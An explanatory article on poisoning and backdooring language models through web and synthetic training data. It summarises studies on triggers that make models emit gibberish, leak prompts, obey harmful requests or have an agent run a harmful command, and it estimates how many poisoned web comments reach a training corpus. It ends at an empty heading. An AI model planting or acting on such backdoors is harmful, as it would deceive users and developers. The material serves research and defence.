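# Data poisoning and synthetic training data: when machine-made data spreads poison, bias and error

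## What data poisoning, synthetic data and model collapse are

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker adds or alters examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Security researchers have studied these attacks since the mid-2000s. The usual targets then were programs such as spam filters and malware detectors, and the training examples came from people or recorded events.

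Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of the text they now learn from is synthetic data, meaning that another model wrote it. Planted poison, social bias and plain errors can therefore pass from one model to the next through this text. One form of this is model collapse, the loss of rare cases, variety and accuracy that occurs when developers repeatedly train models on model output.

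### How a language model learns

A language model learns by predicting text. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of this training. It uses trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific writing, and gives the model most of its knowledge and its command of language.

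Fine-tuning comes later and uses far less data. Developers continue training the model on selected examples, such as instructions paired with good answers, to shape how it behaves. Many now add a stage between the two, called mid-training, which uses more carefully chosen text and longer documents.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a recent textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes two ways of doing it. A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities trains the student to match them. If the teacher gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 4% as the next word, training pushes the student towards the same percentages. A developer who sees only the teacher's text, as is usual with a commercial model, trains the student on that text as if a person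 had written it. The teacher's output is then an ordinary dataset, which other developers can copy and mix with their own, and they may not know which model it came from.

### What developers use synthetic data for

Van Duijn and colleagues reproduce a projection that developers will have used all public human-written text by about 2028. Synthetic data adds to this limited supply and provides kinds of text that people rarely write down, such as long solutions that show every step.

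The most common large-scale use of synthetic data is rewriting, in which a model takes a good web page and changes its style, condenses it, or turns it into questions and answers. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a data supplier generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the 400-billion-parameter model Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web documents. The model doing the rewriting supplies the wording, while the facts come, at least in principle, from the original page.

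Developers can also create question-and-answer pairs with a method called Self-Instruct, in which they give a model a small set of instructions written by people and the model produces new ones along with the answers. Training a weaker model on text written by a stronger one is distillation through text. When a model generates its own training data, the developer normally keeps only the outputs that pass some check, such as solutions that reach the known answer, and trains the same model on those.

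The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi describes its use of synthetic data in unusual detail in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models. Four of the six share a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion, or roughly 45%, are synthetic. Two openly available models, Qwen3-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, wrote the worked mathematics solutions, answering about 250 million problems between them. GPT-OSS-120B also created 259 million programming tasks.

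That second dataset contains a harmless example of a teacher model's habits passing into the data it generates. GPT-OSS-120B ended 73% of the programming tasks with "Good luck!", often adding a rocket emoji. The team noticed the phrase and could remove it because it was easy to see and hardly varied.

Most of the synthetic text in this corpus was added without any check for correctness. The team filtered out defects such as cut-off texts and endless loops, but did not compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated code. It reasons that a model learns from every token, so a solution with a wrong result still provides thousands of tokens of sound working, and the few bad tokens amount to ordinary noise. This seems fair for random errors. It is a weaker defence against an error that the teacher model repeats in the same direction every time, and deliberate poison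 is usually an error of that kind.

Some developers have pretrained models on synthetic data alone. *It's All Training* (2026) compared one such 600-million-parameter model with two otherwise identical models pretrained on Wikipedia and on educational PDF documents. The model pretrained on synthetic data scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests, even after the other two had received extra training in the answer format. Synthetic data is useful at least for models this small, and its risks are unlikely to make developers give it up.

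### Poisoning and backdoors, from 2006 to language models

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse at everything. Targeted poisoning makes it fail on particular inputs the attacker chose in advance. Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a mark on an image or a phrase in a question. Backdoors are the hardest of these to notice, because testers who do not know the trigger never set it off, so the model can pass every normal test.

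Cinà and colleagues trace the first indiscriminate attacks to 2006, in computer security, where they were tricks against particular programs. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) turned one such attack into a mathematical procedure. A support vector machine is a classifier that places a dividing line between two kinds of example, and a few examples near the line determine where it goes. The researchers trained such classifiers on 100 images each to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. Then they added one mislabelled image and adjusted it step by step in whatever direction raised the error most. In the runs they show, that single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

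The experiment assumed that the attacker fully knew the learning method and the training data. Biggio and colleagues call full knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic and treat the result as a worst case. They still take the threat seriously because attackers can often add new data to a training database, even though they can seldom break into it. This is possible because many security systems learn from samples that they collect in the open.

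Targeted and backdoor attacks both date from 2017, and most of the early ones aimed at image classifiers. In one well-known case, the trigger made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The public had seen a cruder version in 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversations with its users, and they taught it to make offensive statements.

Language models give an attacker more places to put poison and more ways to use it than image classifiers, which can only give a wrong label. Because a language model writes free text, a backdoor might make it recommend a product or insert a security hole into computer code. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Data Security in Large Language Models*, say the danger lies mainly in pretraining, where developers gather text from uncurated sources, and in fine-tuning, where a small number of examples has a large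 effect. They cite an attack on medical language models in which poisoning 0.001% of the training tokens was enough to degrade the answers. In a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, that share would be 220 million tokens, which is a lot of text for an attacker to place.

Synthetic data gives attackers another way to poison training data. A model writes the text, and an attacker may have poisoned that model long before it generated the dataset.

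### Three harms that are easy to confuse

Discussions of synthetic data often treat deliberate poisoning, inherited bias and unintended degradation as one problem. All three can leave a student model worse than its developer intended, but they differ in cause, speed and the traces they leave, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

In data poisoning, someone chooses the poisoned examples for a purpose. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, treat this intent as the main difference between poisoning and model collapse. One round of training is enough for poisoning to work. The damage tends to be narrow, with the model behaving normally except on the subject or trigger the attacker selected. In principle, a defender can search for the poisoned examples, remove them and train the model again.

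Inherited bias can arise without anyone intending it. A teacher model picks up a bias from its own training data, such as making engineers men and nurses women, and repeats it in the text it writes for the student. This too takes only one round, though van Duijn and colleagues expect each further round to compound it. The bias shows as a difference between groups and may not change average scores at all, so a developer who looks only at averages can miss it. There is often no single bad example to remove either, because a story about a male engineer is unobjectionable and the bias comes from how many such stories there are. A stranger form of inheritance is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data whose content is unrelated to that trait.

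Unintended degradation, of which model collapse is the main case, requires neither an attacker nor a biased teacher model. It happens when models train on model-generated data. A model produces common things a little too often and rare things a little too seldom, and the next model learns from that less varied output. Xie and Hu describe collapse as a process over several rounds, typically just a few when developers add too little fresh human data. They contrast it with subliminal learning, in which a trait passes to a student model in a single round and may be harmless or even welcome, while collapse is by definition a loss. The signs of collapse are repetitive output and poor performance on unusual subjects, which appear well before ordinary performance suffers.

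These categories can overlap. An attacker can plant a social bias on purpose, and a model that loses information about rare cases will tend to lose information about minorities. It still helps to ask who caused a fault and after how many rounds it appeared before deciding what to do about it.

### Measuring whether poison grows or shrinks

Three rates describe how poison passes from a teacher model to a student model. Suppose a company fine-tunes a teacher on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, and an attacker has slipped in 200 that answer questions about tiredness by recommending a vitamin pill, here called Velmora.

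The **poisoning rate** is the share of the training set that is poisoned: 200 out of 10,000, or 2%.

The **attack success rate** is how often the trained model shows the planted behaviour when tested. If the company asks the teacher 500 new questions about tiredness and 400 of the answers recommend Velmora, the attack success rate is 80%. To test for a backdoor, the tester has to put the trigger into each question.

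The **infection rate** is the share of the teacher's synthetic data that contains the poisoned content. The company has the teacher write 50,000 new pairs on many subjects, and 600 of them recommend Velmora, so the infection rate is 1.2%.

Synthetic data amplifies poison if the poisoned share of the teacher's output is higher than the poisoned share of its training data, and dilutes it if the share is lower. Here the share fell from 2% to 1.2%, so the synthetic data diluted the poison, even though the teacher gives the planted answer four times out of five when the subject comes up.

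The subject seldom came up. Of the 50,000 new questions, 750 concerned tiredness, which is 1.5%, and 80% of 1.5% is 1.2%. In general:

infection rate = share of prompts that set off the behaviour × attack success rate

The same teacher could give the opposite result. If the company had asked for health advice in which 10% of the questions were about tiredness, the infection rate would have been 8%, four times the original poisoning rate. Whether poison is diluted or amplified therefore depends on the prompts as well as the teacher.

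The student's poisoning rate also depends on whether the company adds clean data. If it mixes the 50,000 synthetic pairs with 50,000 clean pairs written by people, the rate falls from 1.2% to 0.6%. This rate measures only how common the poison is in the training data, not how strong its effect will be. The student might still recommend Velmora in most answers about tiredness, and only a test of its attack success rate can show whether it does. Amplification in the wider sense means that a harm is more common or stronger after a round of synthetic data than before it, and a harm's frequency and strength can change in different directions.

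In practice, researchers may count poisoned documents in one place and poisoned tokens in another, and the two shares are not comparable. A clean teacher will also produce some suspicious-looking text by chance, which researchers have to subtract. For bias and collapse there may be no poisoned examples to count, so researchers measure another quantity the same way before and after, such as the share of engineers who are men or the number of different words in the output.

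### The claim that synthetic data makes older risks worse

Thakur and Hausenloy (2025) warn of three dangers in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data*. Malicious actors can use models to mass-produce skewed training data, which lets them carry out an old attack on a new scale. Models that learn from artificial text may stop reflecting real language, customs and moral expectations, particularly if developers retrain them on their own output. Repeated retraining may also cause small biases to build up unpredictably inside systems that nobody can inspect. Thakur and Hausenloy add that rules that follow data from supplier to processor to trainer become less effective when the same people do all three jobs.

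The World Economic Forum's *Synthetic Data* (2025), a briefing for executives and officials, also warns that synthetic data from biased sources can perpetuate or amplify inequality, and that relying on it too heavily can cause model collapse. Van Duijn and colleagues stress the security risks, because synthetic datasets are typically too large to audit in full and the teacher is often a third party's model whose own training data is unknown.

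The argument is plausible, but Thakur and Hausenloy report no experiments, and the works they cite give it only limited support. They cite Biggio and colleagues, among others, for the mass production of skewed data. That experiment involved one doctored image of a digit and no generative model. It showed that poisoning works, which few people doubt, but did not test whether a language model would multiply the poison or lose most of it. They cite a general 2021 survey of bias in machine learning for the build-up of bias under retraining.

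Synthetic data may also limit the spread of poison, bias and error. A teacher model passes on a planted answer only when a prompt elicits it, as the Velmora example shows, and a model that rewrites a web page may drop the unusual phrase that served as a trigger. Thakur and Hausenloy also propose synthetic data as a remedy. Developers could use it to rehearse attacks, to fill gaps where real data under-represents some group or region, and to build training sets around chosen values instead of whatever the web contains. In their view, whether synthetic data helps or harms depends on who controls the generator and how carefully they check its output.

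The claim also combines three predictions that could fail separately. The first is that harmful content becomes more common, or its effect stronger, after passing through a teacher, which the comparison of rates can test. The second is that attacks become cheaper for the attacker. The third is that the harm becomes harder to see. This could be true even if the poison is diluted, because a teacher that rephrases a planted message in 600 ways leaves no fixed string of words for a filter to catch.

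## Poisoned web comments: how much reaches a training corpus

A teacher model can pass poison to a student only if it has been poisoned itself. Pretraining is the most exposed stage, because developers collect that text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Whether such an attack is realistic depends on how much poisoned text it takes to change a model's behavior, and on how much of what an attacker publishes ends up in the training corpus. Researchers have measured both, and have also tested what happens to the poison when a developer has a model rewrite the pages before training.

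### How little poison is enough

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. They then turned every model into a chatbot using only clean data, first by fine-tuning it on good answers and then by preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. They called an attack persistent if the finished chatbot still behaved measurably differently from one trained without the poison.

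They tried four behaviours, each in its own set of models. Three depended on a trigger: answering in gibberish, repeating the text of the prompt (which may contain private instructions), and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, belief manipulation, had no trigger and was meant to make the model prefer one product to a rival, or get a factual comparison wrong, for every user who asked.

Three of the four attacks persisted. The gibberish attack worked best. Some chatbots produced gibberish for nearly every prompt that contained the trigger but were otherwise indistinguishable from clean models. Under a hand-written extraction attack, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did. The planted preferences also appeared in answers to questions that were not in the poisoned data.

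The attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests failed because the models never learned the behaviour, not because safety training removed it. They often answered the trigger with incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a coherent harmful answer takes more examples to learn than gibberish does. They tested lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish attack, which still persisted at 0.001%, or about a million tokens out of 100 billion.

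However, a percentage may be the wrong way to state the attacker's task, because larger models train on more text and a fixed percentage then means more poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that amount. The poison was again meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger.

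They measured perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly damaged text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for any model.

Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data of the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of that of the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoning rate was more than twenty times lower for the larger model. Larger models learn more from each example, which seems to roughly offset the dilution of the poison by extra clean text. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chatbot to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number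 of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

In a 22-trillion-token corpus like the one behind the K2-Horizon models, 420,000 tokens would be about 0.000002%. It is not known whether so small a share would still work. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

Neither study shows that a few hundred documents can plant a dangerous behaviour in a finished commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic later training, and in a side experiment, further clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues did include later training, but they pretrained their models on only about 5% of the text used in a full run. Both teams got their clearest results with attacks that make a model produce gibberish, a behaviour that is easy to learn and measure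 but of limited use to most attackers.

A later experiment suggests that harder behaviours need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a harmful command on the user's computer. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the backdoor survived later training on clean data. In the most effective version, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 1.4% with only 2,500 poisoned documents, though the team tested that amount in a single run with a weaker version of the backdoor. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 250 documents that were enough to make a model produce gibberish.

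The near-fixed count also seems to hold for planted behaviours but not for damage in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the damage random corruption does to a model's overall quality grows with the poisoned share of the data.

Anthropic adds that the attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any chosen text into the corpus, rather than the number of documents.

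### From web page to corpus

Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a training corpus, using Wikipedia as their example. Earlier work had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia in time for the snapshots that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data Zhang and colleagues used, so the poisoned share could reach about 0.27%. But most of the documents in a modern corpus come from ordinary websites, and developers discard most of what they crawl, so poisoned text on those sites may never reach the corpus.

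In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often poisoned web comments would reach a training corpus. They studied comment sections because people can add text there to pages they don't own. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus they used as their example. They replaced comments in the archived pages, rather than on real websites, with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the software that built Dolma 3.

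The poison had to get through several stages:

| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Each percentage applies to what the previous stage let through. The last three multiply to 5.5%, so the whole chain comes to:

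0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Filtering removes about 94% of the poisoned comments that reach it, but the filters were not reacting to the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with about 6% for poisoned pages, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters score each page as a whole, and a few dozen words at the bottom of a long article hardly change the score, so whether the poison gets through depends mostly on the quality of the rest of the page.

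At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. They also point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%), but this comparison assumes that the attacker tries every page in the crawl.

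The 190,000 figure is too high in one respect, because it counts pages drawn at random and an attacker could skip the 96.6% that have no comments. Only about 6,300 poisoned comments would have to appear on pages for 250 to get through. In other respects the estimate is too favourable to the attacker. It assumes strangers can comment on every page that has comments, but in a separate count of 372,883 such pages, only 23% accepted comments without an account. It also leaves out spam protection on the website's own servers, which an archived copy of a page does not show.

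Another problem with using the figure of 250 is document length. The documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37-word comment has about 50, so 250 comments would contain roughly 3% as much poison. The calculation shows how an attacker might get 250 poisoned pages into a corpus, but not that those pages would change the model.

Advertisements, another possible way for outsiders to put text on many pages at once, did not work. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because an advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page before that happens. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but three quarters of the slots held sealed frames whose contents the surrounding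 page cannot read. A few slots yielded text, but it was all Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray program code, not text written by an advertiser.

The 0.13% comes from one corpus's filters, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reproduced the filters of another open corpus, FineWeb, and found they kept 3.0% of archived junk pages from a tool aimed at AI crawlers. The comparable figure for comments is 5.5%, the share that passed the Dolma 3 filters. Propaganda gets at least as far as the archive, where DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found pages from a pro-Kremlin network of websites.

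Because filters judge whole pages, the obvious fix is to handle comments separately. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them on their own, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare a page with earlier copies to see what strangers have added. Website owners could require accounts or limit how fast people post. WordPress, the publishing software, runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its defaults would reach most of them. Developers of models for smaller languages have more reason to worry, because an attacker needs less text to fill a noticeable share of what is online in those languages.

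### What rewriting removes and what it keeps

After filtering, many developers have a model rewrite the web pages, as the supplier of Trinity Large's data did. Rewriting is the first step where synthetic data could stop the poison or pass it on.

Graf and colleagues tested whether poisoned content survives paraphrasing, using the four attacks from Zhang and colleagues. For each attack, they took more than 250 poisoned pages that had passed every filter and split the text into paragraphs of at most 225 words. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and the researchers reassembled the pages. They then checked whether the poisoned content was still there, either by searching for exact strings or by having GPT-4.1 judge.

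| Poison in the original page | Pages tested | What the researchers looked for | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | Trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | 310 | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
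| Claim that one product or company is better than another | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

The difference arises because a paraphrase changes the words of a text but keeps its meaning. Gibberish and triggers that are just odd strings of letters have no meaning to keep, so a model producing good English leaves them out. Rewording also removes word-for-word repetition. But a slanted claim in fluent English has a meaning, which the rewriter has to preserve.

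*RePro* (2025) describes a method for rewriting web pages for pretraining and includes a prompt that tells the model to delete menus, advertising links and other meaningless text, preserve factual details and reasoning, and add no claims of its own. The prompt doesn't include an instruction to check whether the page is true, so the instruction to preserve details covers false statements as well as true ones. Leaving out that check is sensible for a rewriter, since a model that "corrected" every page could introduce its own errors on a huge scale.

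In the third attack, the harmful answer usually survives, but the trigger meant to control it is nearly always lost. Without the trigger, the answer is ordinary harmful text that mostly no longer works as a backdoor, and a toxicity filter has some chance of catching it.

Rewriting diluted all four kinds of poison, but by very different amounts. For slanted claims, rewriting every page would lower the share that reaches the corpus from 0.13% to about 0.09%. An attacker would then need about 285,000 pages instead of 190,000, which is more an inconvenience than a barrier. Rewriting also doesn't help much if the developer trains on the original pages too, because they still contain the gibberish.

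Rewriting may also make the surviving claims harder to find. It varies their wording, and it can remove signs that the text was a comment, such as a username or a chatty tone, so that it reads like part of the article. A developer who wants to treat comments separately would have to separate them before the rewriting.

### What the poison did to trained models

Graf and colleagues tested whether slanted comments change a model by pretraining models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3. Each model's data contained question-and-answer pairs that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations.

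The test used new comparisons of the same two companies. It measured how often the model rated the answer favouring the attacker's choice as more probable than the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models did so a little over half the time. The table gives the increase in percentage points at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, averaged over the three pairs of companies.

| Model size (parameters) | Increase after pretraining | Increase after fine-tuning | Share of the effect that remained |
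|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining left a clear bias of about the same strength at every model size. Fine-tuning removed most of it, and more from the larger models. The values in the last two rows are probably too close to zero to rank. In the 709-million-parameter model, the highest poisoning rate left a smaller bias after fine-tuning than either lower rate did, which looks like noise.

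Larger models do not always shed poison this way. Zhang and colleagues found planted preferences in chatbots of up to 7 billion parameters, after both fine-tuning and preference training, with no clear trend by size. They spread their poison over 100 different comparisons, while Graf and colleagues used all of theirs on one, so a shortage of poison is unlikely to explain their weaker result. The later training may matter more. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the planted command became more reliable as models grew, working on 13.1% of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters and 92.7% at 4 billion. One possible reason is that clean conversations give a model practice at balanced answers but never contain the trigger, so they do little to correct what the model learned about the trigger.

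Before fine-tuning, the results fit the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model therefore trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its bias rose by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000, and its bias rose by 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, the increases were 18.6 points for the smaller model and 17.6 for the larger. A tenth of the poisoning rate had about the same effect on the larger model, much as Souly and colleagues found for gibberish.

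These amounts are much larger than 250 comments. At about 50 tokens per comment, 284,000 tokens is around 5,700 comments in the finished corpus. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try more than 4 million pages to get that many included. Even then, fine-tuning would remove most of the bias if the results for the larger models apply here.

The layout of a comment also mattered. The results in the table come from poison laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Graf and colleagues also tried a plainer question-and-answer layout and one with no labels, which is closer to how people write. All three biased the pretrained models by similar amounts. But after fine-tuning, the unlabelled version had no visible effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter model (a change of −0.3 points), while the question-and-answer version still added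 2.2 points.

Rewriting tends to turn poison into that weaker form. Only about half of the slanted claims that survived GPT-4o-mini's paraphrasing were still laid out as a question and an answer. A rewritten comment may therefore affect a finished chatbot less than the 65% survival rate suggests, although Graf and colleagues did not test this by training models on the rewritten pages.

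## The open web: machine-written pages and deliberate contamination

Planted comments are a tiny part of what a crawler collects. Web pages written entirely by language models are now a much larger part. A developer who never generates synthetic data will still train on some, usually without knowing which model wrote it. Most of these pages probably exist to sell something or attract visitors, but some people publish false or corrupted pages in the hope that models will learn from them.

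### How much of the web models have written

Estimates of the share of web text written by AI range from a tenth to a half, partly because some researchers count everything online and others count only new pages. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026, and ran the text through Open Pangram, a freely available detector. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

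The 35% figure is based only on pages with a publication date in their code. According to the Pew Research Center's methodology, these make up 10–15% of pages, or at most about 1,500 per snapshot, and are not a random selection.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also found about 35%, using a different archive. The researchers took the oldest Internet Archive copy of each sampled page, for pages first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and ran its longest English paragraph through a commercial version of Pangram. Their figure is for pages that were new in mid-2025, while Pew's covers everything dated from late 2022 to mid-2026, so the two results agree less closely than they appear to.

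The highest estimate comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that advises companies on search rankings. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026, tested 55,400 English articles and list-style posts from Common Crawl. It found that about half of those published in early 2026 were written mainly by models, a share that had barely changed in a year. The sample excludes pages that are not articles, such as shop pages, forums and official notices.

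Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the largest measurement in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, using 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. After correcting for detector errors, they estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then.

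The machine-written share of all pages can rise even if the share among new articles holds steady, because new pages gradually replace or outnumber the old ones. A steady share of new articles would not by itself explain why the rise sped up.

Machine-written pages are more common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the lowest group, which is mostly small businesses and personal sites. It appeared on about 6% of pages on American government and university domains, compared with 29.5% on .com. A developer who favours well-linked or institutional sites will therefore collect less machine-written text than the average across all sites suggests.

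### How detector errors distort the figures

A detector looks for patterns of wording that are more common in model output than in human writing. It will flag some pages that people wrote (false positives) and miss some that models wrote. The share it reports is a mixture of correct and false flags:

observed share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives:

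true share = (observed share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. These invented rates show what it would report for three samples of 1,000 pages each.

| Machine-written pages | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Observed share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 6.5% | 2% |
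| 100 | 80 | 45 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 400 | 320 | 30 | 35% | 40% |

When machine-written pages are rare, most flags are false, and the observed share is more than three times the true share. When they are common, the detector misses more pages than it falsely flags, so the observed share is too low. The formula recovers the true share in each case. For the second sample, it gives (0.125 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10.

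This works only if the error rates are right. A researcher who believed the false positive rate was 1% would calculate a true share of 14.6% for the same sample.

The real studies report quite different error rates:

| Study | Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | Open Pangram | About 1% | Not reported |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Pangram v3 | None in a small test of texts over 50 words | None in the same test |
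| Graphite | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 1.4–1.8% | 0.1–2.0% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Open Pangram, with Binoculars as a second detector for English | 4.5% on English-only pages, 28.5% on bilingual pages (Open Pangram) | 28% in English, 64% in other languages (Open Pangram) |

The choice of detector alone can change the estimated share of machine-written pages by several percentage points. Graphite's previous study used one detector, Surfer, which had a false positive rate of 4.2% according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Graphite's newer estimates, averaged over three detectors, are 3.3 percentage points lower.

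The best way to measure a detector's false positives is to run it on old pages. Almost nobody published model-written text before 2022, so nearly every flag on an earlier page is a mistake. Visokay and colleagues had set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection, but it flagged several times that share of old web pages. The false flags clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. The team also ran a newer commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

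The detection rate is harder to estimate, because nobody has a large set of ordinary web pages known to be machine-written. Visokay and colleagues took their rate from test collections where much of the AI text came from 2023 models. They found that Binoculars, their second detector, did hardly better than chance on real web pages, so their estimate of the overall share depends mostly on Open Pangram. They put that share at 22.9% to 24.4%, but the real uncertainty is probably wider.

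A comparison with Pew's result supports this. Both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, and their latest snapshots are a month apart, yet Pew's figure for English pages is 10% and Visokay and colleagues' is 33%. Correcting Pew's 10% with a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 72% gives only about 13%. The 72% is a rough guide, because the two teams set the detector's threshold differently. The corrected figure would reach 33% only if the detector had caught just 28% of the machine-written pages in Pew's sample.

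Page selection may explain some of the remaining gap. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about four in ten of the total, while Pew mentions no minimum length. For now, a range of roughly a tenth to a third of English pages is safer than either figure. Every snapshot series shows a steep rise since 2022.

### Has machine-written web text damaged a model?

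Nobody has shown that machine-written web pages have damaged a released model. Visokay and colleagues expect that future models could write less like people and more like earlier models, but they did not train any. Dolezal and colleagues call model collapse an "empirical concern" now that so much new text is synthetic. They say it is still an open question whether collapse occurs when the text comes from many different models, as it does on the web.

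Such damage would be hard to prove. A researcher would need two versions of a large model, one trained with the machine-written pages and one without, and only a few companies could afford that. Models have become far more capable while the share of AI text has grown, which is evidence against severe general damage. But models could still be gradually losing unusual facts or styles, a loss that ordinary tests would hardly detect.

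Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. A model trained on them would learn from a narrower and more cheerful sample of writing. The team found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month and the rate of false claims. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because 50 fact-checkers assessed five articles each, which comes to fewer than eight articles per month of the study.

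### The Pravda network

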